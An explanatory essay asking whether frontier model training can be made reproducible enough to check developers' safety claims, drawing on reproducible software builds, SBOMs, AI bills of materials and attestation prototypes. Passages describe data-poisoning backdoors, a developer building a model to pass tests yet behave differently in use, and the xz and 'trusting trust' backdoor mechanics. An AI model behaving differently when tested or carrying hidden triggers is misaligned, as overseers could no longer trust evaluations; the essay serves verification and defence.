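# Can Frontier Model Training Be Made Reproducible Enough to Verify Safety Claims?

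## What does it mean to check a safety claim by reproducing training?

A safety claim is a statement that an AI developer publishes about how it made a model or how the model behaves, offered as a reason to trust the model. Checking such a claim by reproducing training means rerunning all or part of the developer's recorded training computation and seeing whether it produces the released model. Software has a precedent in reproducible builds, which let anyone compile published source code and confirm that the result matches the distributed program bit for bit.

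The verifier is the party that checks the claim, such as an auditor, a regulator, a customer or another state. Frontier models are the hardest cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them as general-purpose models no more than a year behind the state of the art.

### How developers make a frontier model

A model consists of weights and the code that runs them. The weights are numbers that set how strongly each unit of a neural network affects the next. Training starts from random weights. The program feeds the network a batch of examples, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the weights to reduce that error, and repeats this many times. The optimizer is the part of the program that calculates each adjustment. It usually keeps a running record of earlier adjustments, called its state.

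The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of building a model. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pretraining, the network learns from billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on smaller, selected sets of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Finally, the developer puts the model inside a product with filters, tools and a user interface, and deploys it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training often continues after release, so a product's weights can change while its name stays the same.

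During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and usually of the optimizer's state. Developers normally use them to restart a run after a chip fails, but a verifier can also re-run training from any of them. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) released a checkpoint for every 100 steps of a training run, along with all the pretraining data and the code, so that anyone can replay a single step. The model has 1.6 billion weights, which is tiny by frontier standards.

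*Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) lists three sources of randomness in a training run: the order of the data, the starting weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. A program computes the "random" numbers from a starting value called the seed, so recording the seed lets someone else repeat every draw on the same machine with the same software. But Donaghy and colleagues point out that an ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip and an Apple chip produce three different sequences from the same seed. Even when all the draws match, rounding in the chips' arithmetic can make two runs diverge.

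### Three claims a verifier might want to check

The first kind of claim is about training data, such as "We used no documents from this list to train the model." The list might contain medical records, or the questions from a safety test that the model later passed. For example, the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), from the company Writer, states that the model's fine-tuning targets contain no scraped personal data or customer content, because the material is entirely synthetic. This claim covers only the answers that the model learned to imitate in fine-tuning, not the data used to pretrain the base model.

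Safety fine-tuning is later training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's stated principles. A developer might claim that it applied the fine-tuning procedure in its published report to a model before release. To check this claim, a verifier would want the checkpoints from before and after the procedure, along with the procedure itself and its data.

The last kind of claim is about model identity, such as "The model that answers customers today is the one that outside testers examined." *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the research organisation FAR.AI of a meeting on verifying AI development, explains that test results may no longer hold if someone has modified the model since the test. Checking this claim means comparing two sets of weights, which does not require re-running training. The other two claims depend on it, however, because even a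 flawless record of how a developer trained one model does not help a customer who is using a different one.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Checking any of the three claims requires a way to identify a file without sharing it. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, which is 64 characters long in the common SHA-256 scheme. The same file always produces the same hash, changing a single bit produces a completely different one, and nobody knows how to construct two files that share a hash. Two people can therefore confirm that they hold identical weights, even terabytes of them, by comparing 64 characters.

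A commitment is a hash that the owner of some data publishes now and opens later by revealing the data. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) gives the usual method, which is to mix a random number into the data before hashing. The random number keeps the data hidden. Without it, an outsider who suspected that the hash came from a certain document could hash that document and look for a match. The commitment still binds the owner, who cannot later open it with different data.

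*OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training that one party runs for another, requires the model's owner to publish the training rule, the number of steps, and commitments to the starting model and dataset before the run begins. After that, nobody can swap in a cleaner dataset unnoticed. The verifier doesn't need to hold much data. Under the scheme in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, it receives only signed hashes and can later demand a random sample of the records behind them.

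A single hash of a whole dataset has a drawback, which is that checking it requires the whole dataset. Merkle trees get round this. Take four documents, A, B, C and D. The developer hashes each of them, and these four hashes are the leaves of the tree. It then works upwards:

- *left* is the hash of A's leaf and B's leaf joined together;
- *right* is the hash of C's leaf and D's leaf joined together;
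- *root* is the hash of *left* and *right* joined together.

The developer publishes only the root. If the verifier later asks for proof that C belongs to the set, the developer hands over C, D's leaf and *left*. The verifier hashes C, joins the result to D's leaf and hashes again to get *right*, then joins *left* to *right*, hashes again and compares the result with the published root. If they match, C was in the set from the start, and the verifier has seen nothing of A, B or D except hashes. Even for a billion documents, the proof takes only about thirty hashes. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each leaf also covers the training example's source and licence.

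The proof shows that C is in the committed set. In this simple form, it cannot show that some fifth document is absent without opening every leaf, and the claim "we used no documents from this list" is a claim about absence. It also doesn't show that the training program read only the committed set. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges the same limit in its own ledger, which protects the integrity of the records but doesn't establish that the training was computed correctly. Re-running is meant to close that second gap. The verifier takes the committed data and a committed checkpoint, runs the training steps, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

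### How close does the second run have to come?

The strongest standard is that the rerun produces exactly the weights on record, bit for bit, which a verifier can check by comparing two hashes. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from bitwise reproducibility, which people often conflate. They call a computation deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine, and reserve "bitwise reproducible" for one that also gives the same result on different kinds of hardware. The stricter property is more useful to an outside verifier, who will seldom own a copy of the developer's cluster.

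A weaker standard accepts results that are equal within a tolerance. *SciCheck* (2026) re-runs short segments of training from a committed checkpoint and measures how far the new weights are from the recorded ones, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. If the developer reported the segment honestly, the two sets of weights differ only by rounding noise. Someone has to decide how much noise to allow, and a developer can cheat within that allowance. For example, adding one document to a large batch may shift the weights by less than the tolerance. The verifier, or someone the verifier trusts, must also have the actual weights to compare, because nearly equal files have entirely different hashes.

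A tolerance can at least be tested. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of tools for reading a model's internal features, promises byte-identical result files inside one fixed software environment and agreement to one part in ten thousand everywhere else. The audit includes a test that deliberately corrupts a result by one percent to confirm that the check fails.

The weakest standard requires only the same average behaviour over repeated runs. Runs sometimes agree closely. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a model with three billion weights, trained from three different seeds, averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of benchmarks. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty runs of smaller models and found training largely consistent across seeds, with some outliers. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that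 benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights, and still varied substantially when only the starting weights changed and not the data order. A somewhat lower score on one rerun is therefore very weak evidence against a developer.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) describes similar levels of reproducibility for running finished models, from byte-identical replay, through stable task results, to stable aggregate statistics. For training, stable aggregate statistics seem to me too weak a standard for any of the three claims.

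Matching averages can show that a recipe produces models of roughly this kind, but not that it produced a particular set of weights. A developer who added a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) to the data would probably pass the check because, as Donaghy and colleagues note, a backdoor takes only a few data points. Frontier training runs also cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, so nobody is going to repeat them often enough to compute an average.

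### A true account of training and a safe model

Re-running training shows whether the weights came from the stated process, but not whether that process yields a safe model. Brundage and colleagues' terms for this difference are verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or of the organisation behind it.

Many published claims combine a claim about how a model was trained with a claim about how it behaves. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) give the example of a developer who says that reinforcement learning from human feedback cut toxic outputs by 80% compared with the base model. A rerun could confirm that the developer applied the training to that base model, but checking the 80% figure requires testing the outputs. Whether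 an 80% cut is enough to justify release is a matter of judgement that neither the rerun nor the test can settle. Even the rerun is not feasible at present, because it requires the reward model, which scores outputs during training and which developers almost never release.

Knowing how a model was trained still helps in judging its safety. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, warn that a developer can build a model to do well on particular tests but behave differently in use. Tests of the finished weights may miss this, but an auditor with a reliable record of the training data can look for evidence of it there too.

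### Why documents alone leave the gap open

Developers already publish many documents about their systems, including safety cases and system cards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. A system card is a report on a model's tests that developers release with the model.

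Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, argues in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that outsiders cannot verify the process behind these documents. Tang notes that the inspectors' tools may be open source, but no outsider can confirm that the inspected system is the one they are using, or that the transcript of the inspection is complete. Today's "Model 4.5" might be a different model from tomorrow's. Even an honest system card has this problem, because nothing in it connects the words to a particular set of weights.

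Tang proposes three remedies. First, developers would publish an identity hash with every deployed version and run the model so that others can replay its outputs exactly. Second, they would record the system-card tests inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can sign a statement of what it ran. Third, they would place the tested model in escrow, to be opened on a preset schedule, for instance once public models surpass it on every tracked risk. Until the escrow opens, outsiders lack the weights needed to replay outputs, so they could not tell from the hash alone which model is answering. Tang suggests covering this period with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a committed model produced a given output without revealing anything else about the model.

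These steps deal with the model's identity and the record of the tests. They would not show what data went into the model or whether the developer carried out the safety fine-tuning it described, because a hash identifies the weights but not how they were produced. Publishing everything would not settle these questions either. Aguirre and Millet point out that a developer could present a false or partial training set, and that even identical code and data can produce different weights on a second run. So a verifier who retrains from the published materials and gets a different model cannot tell from the mismatch alone whether the developer lied.

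## What have reproducible software builds shown, and how far does the comparison hold?

Software developers have a similar problem with mismatches. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the file that a computer runs. Most users download the binary without looking at the source. If someone compiles the published source and gets a file that differs from the download, an attacker may have tampered with the download, or the compiler may just have written the current date into the new file.

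### Clean source code, compromised program

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture published in 1984, the Unix designer Ken Thompson explained why reading a program's source code is not enough to trust it. He altered a C compiler in two ways. It added a back door whenever it compiled Unix's login program, and it added both alterations whenever it compiled a compiler, even from a clean copy of its own source. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the source code, and anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong, yet each new compiler would still contain them. He warned that the same trick would work in an assembler, a loader or a chip's microcode, where it would be even harder to detect.

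A simpler attack is to break into the machine that builds the software and alter the program there. Attackers did this to SolarWinds, a maker of network-management tools, which then signed the altered program and sent it to its customers. *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (Cannon, 2026) cites SolarWinds as a reason to let independent parties check that a program matches its source code.

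### How a reproducible build works

Debian is a free operating system made up of tens of thousands of programs and libraries, called packages. Holger Levsen has worked on making them reproducible since 2014. Levsen (2026) specifies in *reproduce.debian.net* that a rebuilder must have the same source code, build environment and build instructions.

The developer first specifies the exact inputs. The Tor Project, which makes a browser for anonymous web browsing, identifies the version of each piece of source code by its hash (Tor Project, *Deterministic Builds Part Two*). The build system then records the environment. Debian's system writes the versions of the compilers and libraries to a .buildinfo file, which Levsen compares to a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components. An independent rebuilder then recreates this environment on another machine, follows the same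 instructions, and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the distributed file. Tor lets several builders sign the same list of hashes, so stealing one builder's signing key isn't enough to fool a careful user.

Debian's *Reproducible builds* lists the ways its release team expects the two machines to differ, including the clock, processor model, number of cores, amount of memory and kernel version. The package is still supposed to come out the same. Training is much more sensitive to hardware, because moving to a different chip can change the rounding and therefore the weights.

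When the hashes don't match, a tool called diffoscope unpacks both files and displays the differences. Timestamps are a very common cause of mismatches. Debian's developers chose the date of the latest changelog entry as a reference, and build tools now replace any later date with it. File order is another cause, because a script that lists a folder may get the files in whatever order the disk stores them. Tor's developers sorted the lists, then found that sorting gives different results under different language settings, so they made every build use the same settings.

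Build paths took longer to deal with. Compilers write the full location of the source files into debugging information, so building in a different folder changes the binary. According to Reproducible Builds' *History*, Debian's developers first tried a compiler option that replaces the path, but the compiler recorded the option, including the path. They then tried correcting the paths after the build, but this left a table of text in a different order. They eventually agreed to build everything in a standard location and record the path.

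Tor's developers also had to delete signatures that Firefox's build process made with a random, throwaway key. On Windows, three bytes varied for no reason they could find, so they overwrote them.

Removing such harmless differences is worthwhile because someone otherwise has to investigate each one to learn that it is harmless. The manual for GNU Mes, a project for building compilers up from a small base of source code, calls these investigations highly impractical. If differences are left unexplained, an attacker can hide a malicious change among them.

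### Thirteen years from first experiments to a rule

Cygnus, a software company, built the GNU tools reproducibly in the early 1990s, but other developers largely forgot about it. In 2000 and 2007, proposals for reproducible builds on Debian's mailing lists met with little enthusiasm. In 2011, Bitcoin developers wrote a tool called Gitian so that users could check that their Bitcoin software was genuine. Tor adopted Gitian in 2013, the year of Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance. The Tor Project's *Deterministic Builds Part One* says the work took one developer more than two months full-time.

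Debian's effort began at a conference in July 2013. That September, a volunteer rebuilt 5,240 packages and found that 24% were reproducible. The share rose to 67% in a larger test in January 2014 and to 83% of the main archive by early 2015. Some of this rise occurred because the developers had stopped trying to handle different build paths, which made the test easier. In 2017, LWN reported that 95% of 25,000 packages were reproducible.

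Progress on the rest has been slow. By Levsen's figures for May 2026, 97.2% of packages built for ordinary 64-bit PCs were reproducible in "forky", the next version of Debian, as were 98.3% of packages that work on any processor. These figures come from rebuilding the files that Debian distributes. In a separate stress test that deliberately varies the build conditions, 95.4% of packages were reproducible, 3.3% failed to match, and most of the rest failed to build, according to Reproducible Builds. Gevers, of Debian's release team, argues that rebuilding the distributed files is the test that matters to users.

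That same month, Debian began to enforce reproducibility. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian's software now blocks new packages from entering the next release if nobody can reproduce them, and blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now. In the slides, Levsen calls full reproducibility a political decision rather than a technical one. That seems right for the last few percent, but getting that far took 4,347 bug fixes.

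The funding was small. Guerrero Lopez (2015), in *Reproducible Builds get funded by the Core Infrastructure Initiative*, reported a $200,000 grant to Levsen and another Debian developer, Jérémy Bobbio, from a fund backed by more than 20 companies. The Linux Foundation (2016), which managed the fund, renewed the support the next year and added four more developers. Levsen credits well over a hundred contributors in his slides.

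### Does it work outside Debian?

Debian has strict rules and a fairly limited set of packages, so its success might not carry over. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025) tested the much larger collection of Nix, a package manager that builds each package in isolation from fully specified inputs. The study carried out 709,816 builds from 17 snapshots of the collection, dated 2017 to 2023, and compared the results with the files Nix had originally distributed. Apart from a dip in 2020, between 69% and 91% were bitwise reproducible, with an upward trend, and more than 99% at least built successfully. About 15% of the mismatched packages analysed contained a build date.

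The dip in 2020 came from an update to pip, Python's package installer, which cut the reproducible share of Nix's Python packages to 6%. By April 2023 the share was 98%. Many fixes were accidental. The researchers found no mention of reproducibility in 93 of the 100 fixes they sampled.

Results are far worse where nobody controls the build environment. Most Python users download packages from a public site called PyPI, and Cannon notes that Python still has no defined way to do reproducible builds. The July report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a study of 12,180 popular PyPI releases, in which two automated tools produced identical files for only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. The study also introduced a program that ignores differences it can explain by fixed rules, which accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that used equivalent source code. Nix's 98% for Python packages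 suggests that recording and controlling the build environment accounts for most of the gap.

Reproducibility can also decay. The July report covers another study, of 18,904 Android app versions that the app store F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. The researchers could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those matched. Most of the failures occurred because other software that the build needed was no longer available. An AI developer who wants a run to be checkable in five years would have to keep the software as well as the data and checkpoints.

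Independent rebuilders are still scarce. Levsen counted five or six public rebuilding services for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. In 2017, LWN reported a hope that users could one day refuse any package that too few people had rebuilt identically. Malka and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, with few exceptions, the infrastructure for this did not exist.

### Checking the compiler

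An ordinary rebuild doesn't stop Thompson's attack, because every rebuilder might use the same compromised compiler. David Wheeler's 2009 dissertation describes a defence called diverse double-compiling. Suppose a tester has the source code of compiler A and a binary that A's developers say they made by compiling this source with A itself. The tester compiles A's source with an unrelated compiler, B. The resulting compiler should behave as A's source specifies, although its file differs from A's binary because B translates code differently. The tester then uses it to compile A's source again. If A's original binary has no hidden back door and compilation is deterministic, the new binary matches it bit for bit. If the original has a back door that B doesn't share, the files differ.

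Wheeler wrote in a comment on Tor's first post that he had tried the method on gcc, a widely used compiler, and on a deliberately subverted Lisp compiler. Tor's developers planned to repeat the process on several Linux distributions and types of processor, since malware could also hide in the rest of the operating system.

An auditor could use this method on the compilers behind open-source training software, but couldn't apply it directly to the weights. Two unrelated training programs would round numbers differently and so produce different weights, even if neither had been tampered with.

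### The xz backdoor

In March 2024, software engineer Andres Freund found a back door in xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include, after noticing that logins had become about half a second slower. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer. Jia Tan hid malicious code in what looked like test files for the decompressor and added a script to the release archive. During the build, the script extracted the code and put it into the xz library. On some systems, this would have let an attacker run commands through the remote login service.

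Reproducible builds would not have caught the xz back door, because anyone who rebuilt the software from the release archive under the same conditions would have compiled it in too, and the hashes would have matched. As Levsen wrote in the slides, insecure software remains insecure when built reproducibly.

The malicious script was in the release archive but not in the project's public code repository, so comparing the two could have flagged it. The July report describes VCAligner, a tool that matches release archives to the repository versions they came from and sorts the differences into added and altered files. This kind of check would not have flagged the test files, because they were also in the repository, publicly available but in a form nobody could read.

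A training dataset has this weakness on a much larger scale. A verifier could reproduce a training run perfectly and still get a model with a back door if the committed data contained poisoned documents.

### Software builds and training runs compared

| | Building free software | Training a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one rebuild | A little over a minute of machine time per package, on average, in the study by Malka and colleagues | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system |
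| Secrecy of inputs | Anyone can download the source code and usually the compiler | Developers keep the data and training code secret, and usually the weights |
| Readability of the source | Programmers can read the code, though they may miss things | Nobody can read billions of documents, or predict from them exactly what a model will learn |
| Human intervention during the run | Normally none, because a script controls the build | Engineers may restart the run, change its settings or skip data |
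| Possible rebuilders | Anyone with a suitable computer | A few companies and governments, some of them the developer's rivals |

Human intervention may be the easiest difference to deal with. Meta restarted the training of its OPT-175B model manually at least 35 times in two months, according to its 2022 account, and changed the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) when training became unstable. These decisions don't prevent an exact rerun as long as the developer logs each one and the step at which it took effect. A verifier can then treat the log as another input and replay a decision, such as skipping 300 batches, without knowing why an engineer made it.

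Cost and the number of rebuilders are harder problems. In *ChatGPT says*, an LWN comment about open-source AI, mirabilos (2024) suggested that it would be tolerable if most people could not afford to regenerate a model, provided that an independent party had reproduced exactly the same model once. Debian doesn't have many public rebuilders either, but anyone who distrusts them can set up another, and Levsen urges people in his slides to do so instead of putting all their trust in him. With a frontier model, the public would have to trust whichever organisation did the rebuild.

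Nearly all of the evidence above comes from free software, so a verifier has little precedent to follow when a developer keeps its training secret. The developer could give an auditor confidential access, but then only that auditor could do the check.

I think the most serious difference is readability. A reproducible build is useful because people can examine the source code, which many can analyse, instead of the binary, which few can. A reproduced training run lets them examine the dataset and training code instead of the weights. This helps with specific factual claims, such as whether the developer used a certain document. It helps much less with the claim that a model has no hidden behaviour, because nobody can establish that by reading the data.

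### Hatta's seven requirements

People who work on open-source AI have argued about similar questions, mostly in terms of what a developer must publish, and Hatta (2026) reviews the dispute in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*. In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative issued a definition that requires a developer to release the code, the weights, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The data can stay private, partly because copyright and privacy law often prevent developers from sharing it. The Software Freedom Conservancy objected that information about data is no substitute for the data. Some Debian developers held that most models meeting the definition would not qualify for inclusion in Debian.

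The highest level of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework is stricter and requires the raw training data, intermediate checkpoints and logs. Hatta points out that even this does not guarantee that someone who rebuilds the model will get identical weights. He argues that reproducibility should do for AI what copyleft did for software. Copyleft licences require anyone who distributes a program to pass on its source code, but this protects users only if the source matches the program.

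Hatta proposes seven requirements. He addresses them to artificial general intelligence, by which he means systems that can improve or replicate themselves, but says that the first five can apply to existing and near-term systems. A closed developer, meaning one that keeps its data and weights private, could meet some of them:

1. *List every input*, including the exact data, code, settings, starting weights, optimizer states, software and hardware. A closed developer could keep this list privately, publish a commitment to it and show it to an auditor.
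2. *Make training deterministic*, or state in advance how much numerical difference is acceptable and how to test for it. This requires no disclosure to the public, though it can slow training down.
3. *Tie the run to specified software and hardware*, or supply libraries that remove the differences between machines. A closed developer could do this too, if it is willing to describe its cluster to the auditor.
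4. *Have third parties retrain or at least run the model* and publish hashes of the results. The developer can't do this alone. It would have to give outsiders access to the weights, and to the data as well if they are to retrain.
5. *Log self-improvement*, by keeping a signed record of every checkpoint, every change that the system makes to its own training code, and every dataset that it produces. A closed developer could keep such a log and publish only its hashes.
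6. *Preserve verifiability through self-improvement*, so that whatever training code the system writes for itself is also reproducible. Nobody can meet this at present, and Hatta calls it a research target.
7. *Keep the costs sustainable.* This constrains whoever sets the rules more than the developer. Hatta would start with small, specialised models and let third parties rebuild only samples of a training run.

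So a closed developer could satisfy the requirements on inputs, determinism, hardware and logging without making its data or weights public. But Hatta wants any third party to be able to check that a model came from its stated sources, and if the developer complied privately, only the auditors it admitted could do that. Hatta doesn't expect full rebuilds of the largest models. He writes that, at 2026 prices, requiring one for a model with a trillion weights would not be a meaningful obligation for most organisations.

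## What has happened with software bills of materials, and can an AI version do better?

Hatta's first requirement, a list of every input to training, has a counterpart in ordinary software. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists the components in a program, many of which other people wrote. A simplified entry for a made-up package might look like this:

```
name:         quickzip
version:      2.4.1
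producer:     Quickzip Project
identifier:   pkg:npm/quickzip@2.4.1
licence:      MIT
SHA-256:      9c1f07...e27a
included in:  PhotoShare 5.0
```

The main use of an SBOM is to respond to newly discovered flaws. If someone reports a security hole in quickzip 2.4.1, a hospital that keeps SBOMs for its software can search them for the package. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies, adds that if the package isn't listed, the hospital should be able to conclude that the flaw doesn't affect it. The hospital can only rely on that conclusion if the list is complete.

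### How governments came to ask for SBOMs

In May 2021, President Biden signed an executive order that led the US government to define what a usable SBOM contains, and the first "minimum elements" came out that July. FOSSA's *CISA Releases 2026 Minimum SBOM Elements* lists their seven fields: supplier, component name, version, other identifiers, dependency relationships, the SBOM's author, and its timestamp. CISA's revision of July 2026 has 17 fields. The new ones include each component's hash and licence, and a digital signature from the SBOM's author. Authors should also state whether missing information is unknown to them or withheld. The revision is guidance and creates no new legal duties.

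The US government also tried requiring statements about how suppliers work. Under memoranda from 2022 and 2023, federal agencies had to collect a form in which each software supplier attested that it followed secure development practices. Like an AI developer's statement about safety fine-tuning, the form described a process that the buyer had not seen. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) recounts that in 2025 the Trump administration dropped a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules. On January 23, 2026, the White House budget office cancelled the requirement, complaining of "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Each agency now sets its own requirements. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner writes on behalf of the industry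 group SAFECode that the form was not especially burdensome, because any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly have met the standard behind it.

The European Union is moving in the opposite direction. Its Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, the duty to report exploited flaws and serious incidents began on September 11, 2026, and the rest of the law applies in full from December 11, 2027. Products on the market by then are generally subject only to the reporting duty unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

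### How accurate are SBOMs?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six SBOM tools on 3,287 public code repositories in October 2024, then repeated the experiment a year later with the latest versions. The average agreement between pairs of tools on which packages a project contained was 7.8% for C and C++, 10.1% for Python and 12.8% for Java, and it was no better a year later. On average, a tool's results matched those of its own earlier version for only about half of the packages, so a company that updates its SBOM tool may get a very different list for software that hasn't changed.

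All six tools filled in every field that the SBOM formats make mandatory, but these fields mostly describe the SBOM document itself. The package licences that the tools listed were correct less than 20% of the time. In two projects, a pair of tools gave different hashes for what appeared to be the same file. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of a common way to name files and of clear instructions for reproducing the hashes.

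In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) looked into why tools disagree. They ran three tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects and compared the results with the projects' lockfiles, which record the exact version of every package a project installs. The table gives the average share of those packages that each tool listed.

| Tool | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
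| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

Most of the differences came from design choices. Programmers install some packages only to build or test their software, and the finished program doesn't need them. For one JavaScript project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the program needed and none of the 4,930 others, but for projects that used a different package manager it listed both kinds. Either choice is defensible, because SPDX and CycloneDX, the two common SBOM formats, don't precisely define which packages belong on the list. Other gaps are harder to defend. Syft and Trivy produced an empty SBOM when a project had no lockfile. None of the three tools ever filled in the supplier field, which had been one of the US government's seven SBOM fields since 2021.

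Many organisations have started producing SBOMs, but recipients seem to make little use of them. In *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, 78% of respondents said their organisations had begun adopting SBOMs, but only 9% had a mature, automated system. Interviews in *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) indicated that software organisations were not yet using the SBOMs they received. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) reports that customers outside the software industry don't know what to do with SBOMs. In a 2022 Linux Foundation survey cited by *Wild SBOMs* (2025), however, 40% of organisations said they were already consuming SBOMs. The difference may partly depend on how "consuming" is defined, because an organisation can receive and store a file without analysing it.

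Manufacturers will have to supply SBOMs in the EU from December 2027, before anyone can reliably check that the lists are accurate. Two tools seldom produce the same list for the same software, and few customers look closely enough to notice an error.

CISA's guidance doesn't solve this problem because it treats the accuracy and completeness of SBOMs as out of scope. It does suggest that recipients analyse the program itself to find unlisted components. That is feasible for ordinary software, but *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the software-security company Semgrep, points out that nobody can take a model's weights apart in the same way. A verifier who suspects that a developer left a dataset off its list has no comparable way to look for it in the finished model.

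### What an AI bill of materials records

An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, extends the list to models and datasets. According to sbomqs' *Minimum Elements*, CycloneDX treats a model as a component of type "machine-learning-model", with a model card (a short descriptive document) that covers its training techniques. Each training dataset is a separate component of type "data". Friedman and Leiserson (2026) write in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, that SPDX can also describe models and datasets, including their licences, provenance and lineage (the earlier models or datasets they were derived from).

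The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a shared vision for these lists in June 2025 and followed it with detailed guidance in May 2026. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) sets out about fifty elements, all voluntary, in seven groups. For a model, they include a hash of the weights, the training techniques and the model's predecessors. For a dataset, they include a hash, the sources, how the data were collected, cleaned and labelled, and whether they contain personal or copyrighted material.

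Friedman and Leiserson argue that the G7 list can't serve as a baseline because nothing in it is mandatory and some elements, such as "security controls", are open-ended. They propose a shorter list that they think developers could fill in today, with names, versions, hashes, licences and suppliers. They would postpone items like a dataset's country of origin and processing history, because developers have no consistent way to record them. Even hashing is difficult for very large or scattered collections of documents. A Merkle root would provide one short identifier for a whole dataset, though the developer would have to publish a new root whenever the data changed.

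Even a complete G7-style AIBOM would not contain enough information for a verifier to re-run training. The G7 list has no entries for random seeds, data order, checkpoints or the chips used in training. Its suggested entry for training techniques is a link to documentation such as a model card. A verifier checking whether the developer carried out its safety fine-tuning would therefore be relying on the same kind of document in which the developer made that claim.

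The disagreements over which packages to list are also likely to recur with AI. Two honest developers could make different choices about whether to list the data used to train a reward model. If they used another company's model to write synthetic examples, they could also differ on whether to list the documents that model was trained on. Their lists would then not be comparable.

Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so these fields will often be empty for the most widely used models. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation about training data, but not an AIBOM. Friedman and Leiserson still want AIBOMs to include these fields, with each gap marked as a "known unknown". CISA's distinction between unknown and withheld information would help auditors. If a developer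 marks a dataset's sources as withheld, an auditor knows that the developer has a record and can ask to see it in confidence, but confidential access won't help if the developer doesn't know the sources.

### What a signature shows

A developer can sign its weights, its AIBOM or both. The signing software hashes the file and uses a private key, which only the developer holds, to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. If the AIBOM contains the hash of the weights, signing it also ties the AIBOM to one particular model.

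A valid signature doesn't show that the list is accurate. A developer who leaves out an embarrassing dataset can still sign the shortened list, and SolarWinds signed its program without knowing that attackers had altered it. A signature on a file also doesn't show that customers are using the model in that file.

Signatures also protect only people who check them. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2024) examined four tools for reading SBOMs and found that none required the files to be signed. To test this, the researchers changed the version numbers in an SBOM and fed the altered file to one of the tools. An attacker could do the same to make a vulnerable component look like a safe version.

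Signing does make it easier to hold a developer responsible. Friedman and Leiserson point out that contract law and laws against false claims can discourage suppliers from making false attestations if the requirements are clear enough. A signed entry that names a dataset and gives its hash is much more specific than a sentence in a system card, so it would be harder to explain away in court.

### A prototype that recorded the training itself

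A signature records what the developer asserts about training. In July 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, and the startup Mithril Security released a prototype called AICert that was meant to record what a computer actually did. Aguirre and Millet rule out checking an AIBOM by retraining the model, so AICert collects evidence during the original run, with the help of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that most servers already have. It works as follows:

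1. When the server starts, the system takes hashes of the firmware, the program that loads the operating system, and critical system files. If someone has altered any of these, the hashes differ from the expected ones.
2. The system hashes the fine-tuning procedure and the training data.
3. After fine-tuning, the TPM binds these inputs to the resulting weights.
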